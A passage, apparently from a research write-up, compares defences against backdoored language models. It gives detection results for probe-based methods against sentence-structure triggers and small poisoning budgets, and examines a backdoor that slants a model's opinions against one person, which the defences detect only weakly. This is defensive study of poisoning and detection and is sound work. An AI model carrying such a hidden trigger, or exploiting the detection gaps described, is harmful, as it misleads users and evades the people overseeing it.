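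Attaching the probe can disturb a trigger that consists of a sentence structure. The area under the curve fell to 93.7% for such a trigger, but rose to 96.5% when the defender used three probes. Poisoning fewer examples did not help the attacker much, because with ten poisoned examples the backdoor worked less often and the area under the curve still stayed above 99%.

If triggers are rare in everyday use, a 5% rate of false flags would mean that nearly all flagged requests are harmless, as with ConfGuard. BEAT also requires a model that normally refuses harmful requests, so it would not detect a backdoor that inserts bugs into code.

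### Slanted opinions

A backdoor that makes a model write negatively about one person produces no fixed malicious string. FreqRank would probably return the person's name and job title, since most answers would repeat them. Each critical sentence could be defensible by itself, and the slant might be visible only across many answers.

A defender could ask the same questions about a similar public figure and have a judge model score the tone. But a clean model may also reflect differences in people's reputations, so a gap in tone doesn't show that anyone planted it. Comparing the answers with an unrelated model's has a similar weakness, because that model may also be slanted. CleanGen removed most of the planted negative statements about Joe Biden without a definition of bias, but it requires token probabilities.
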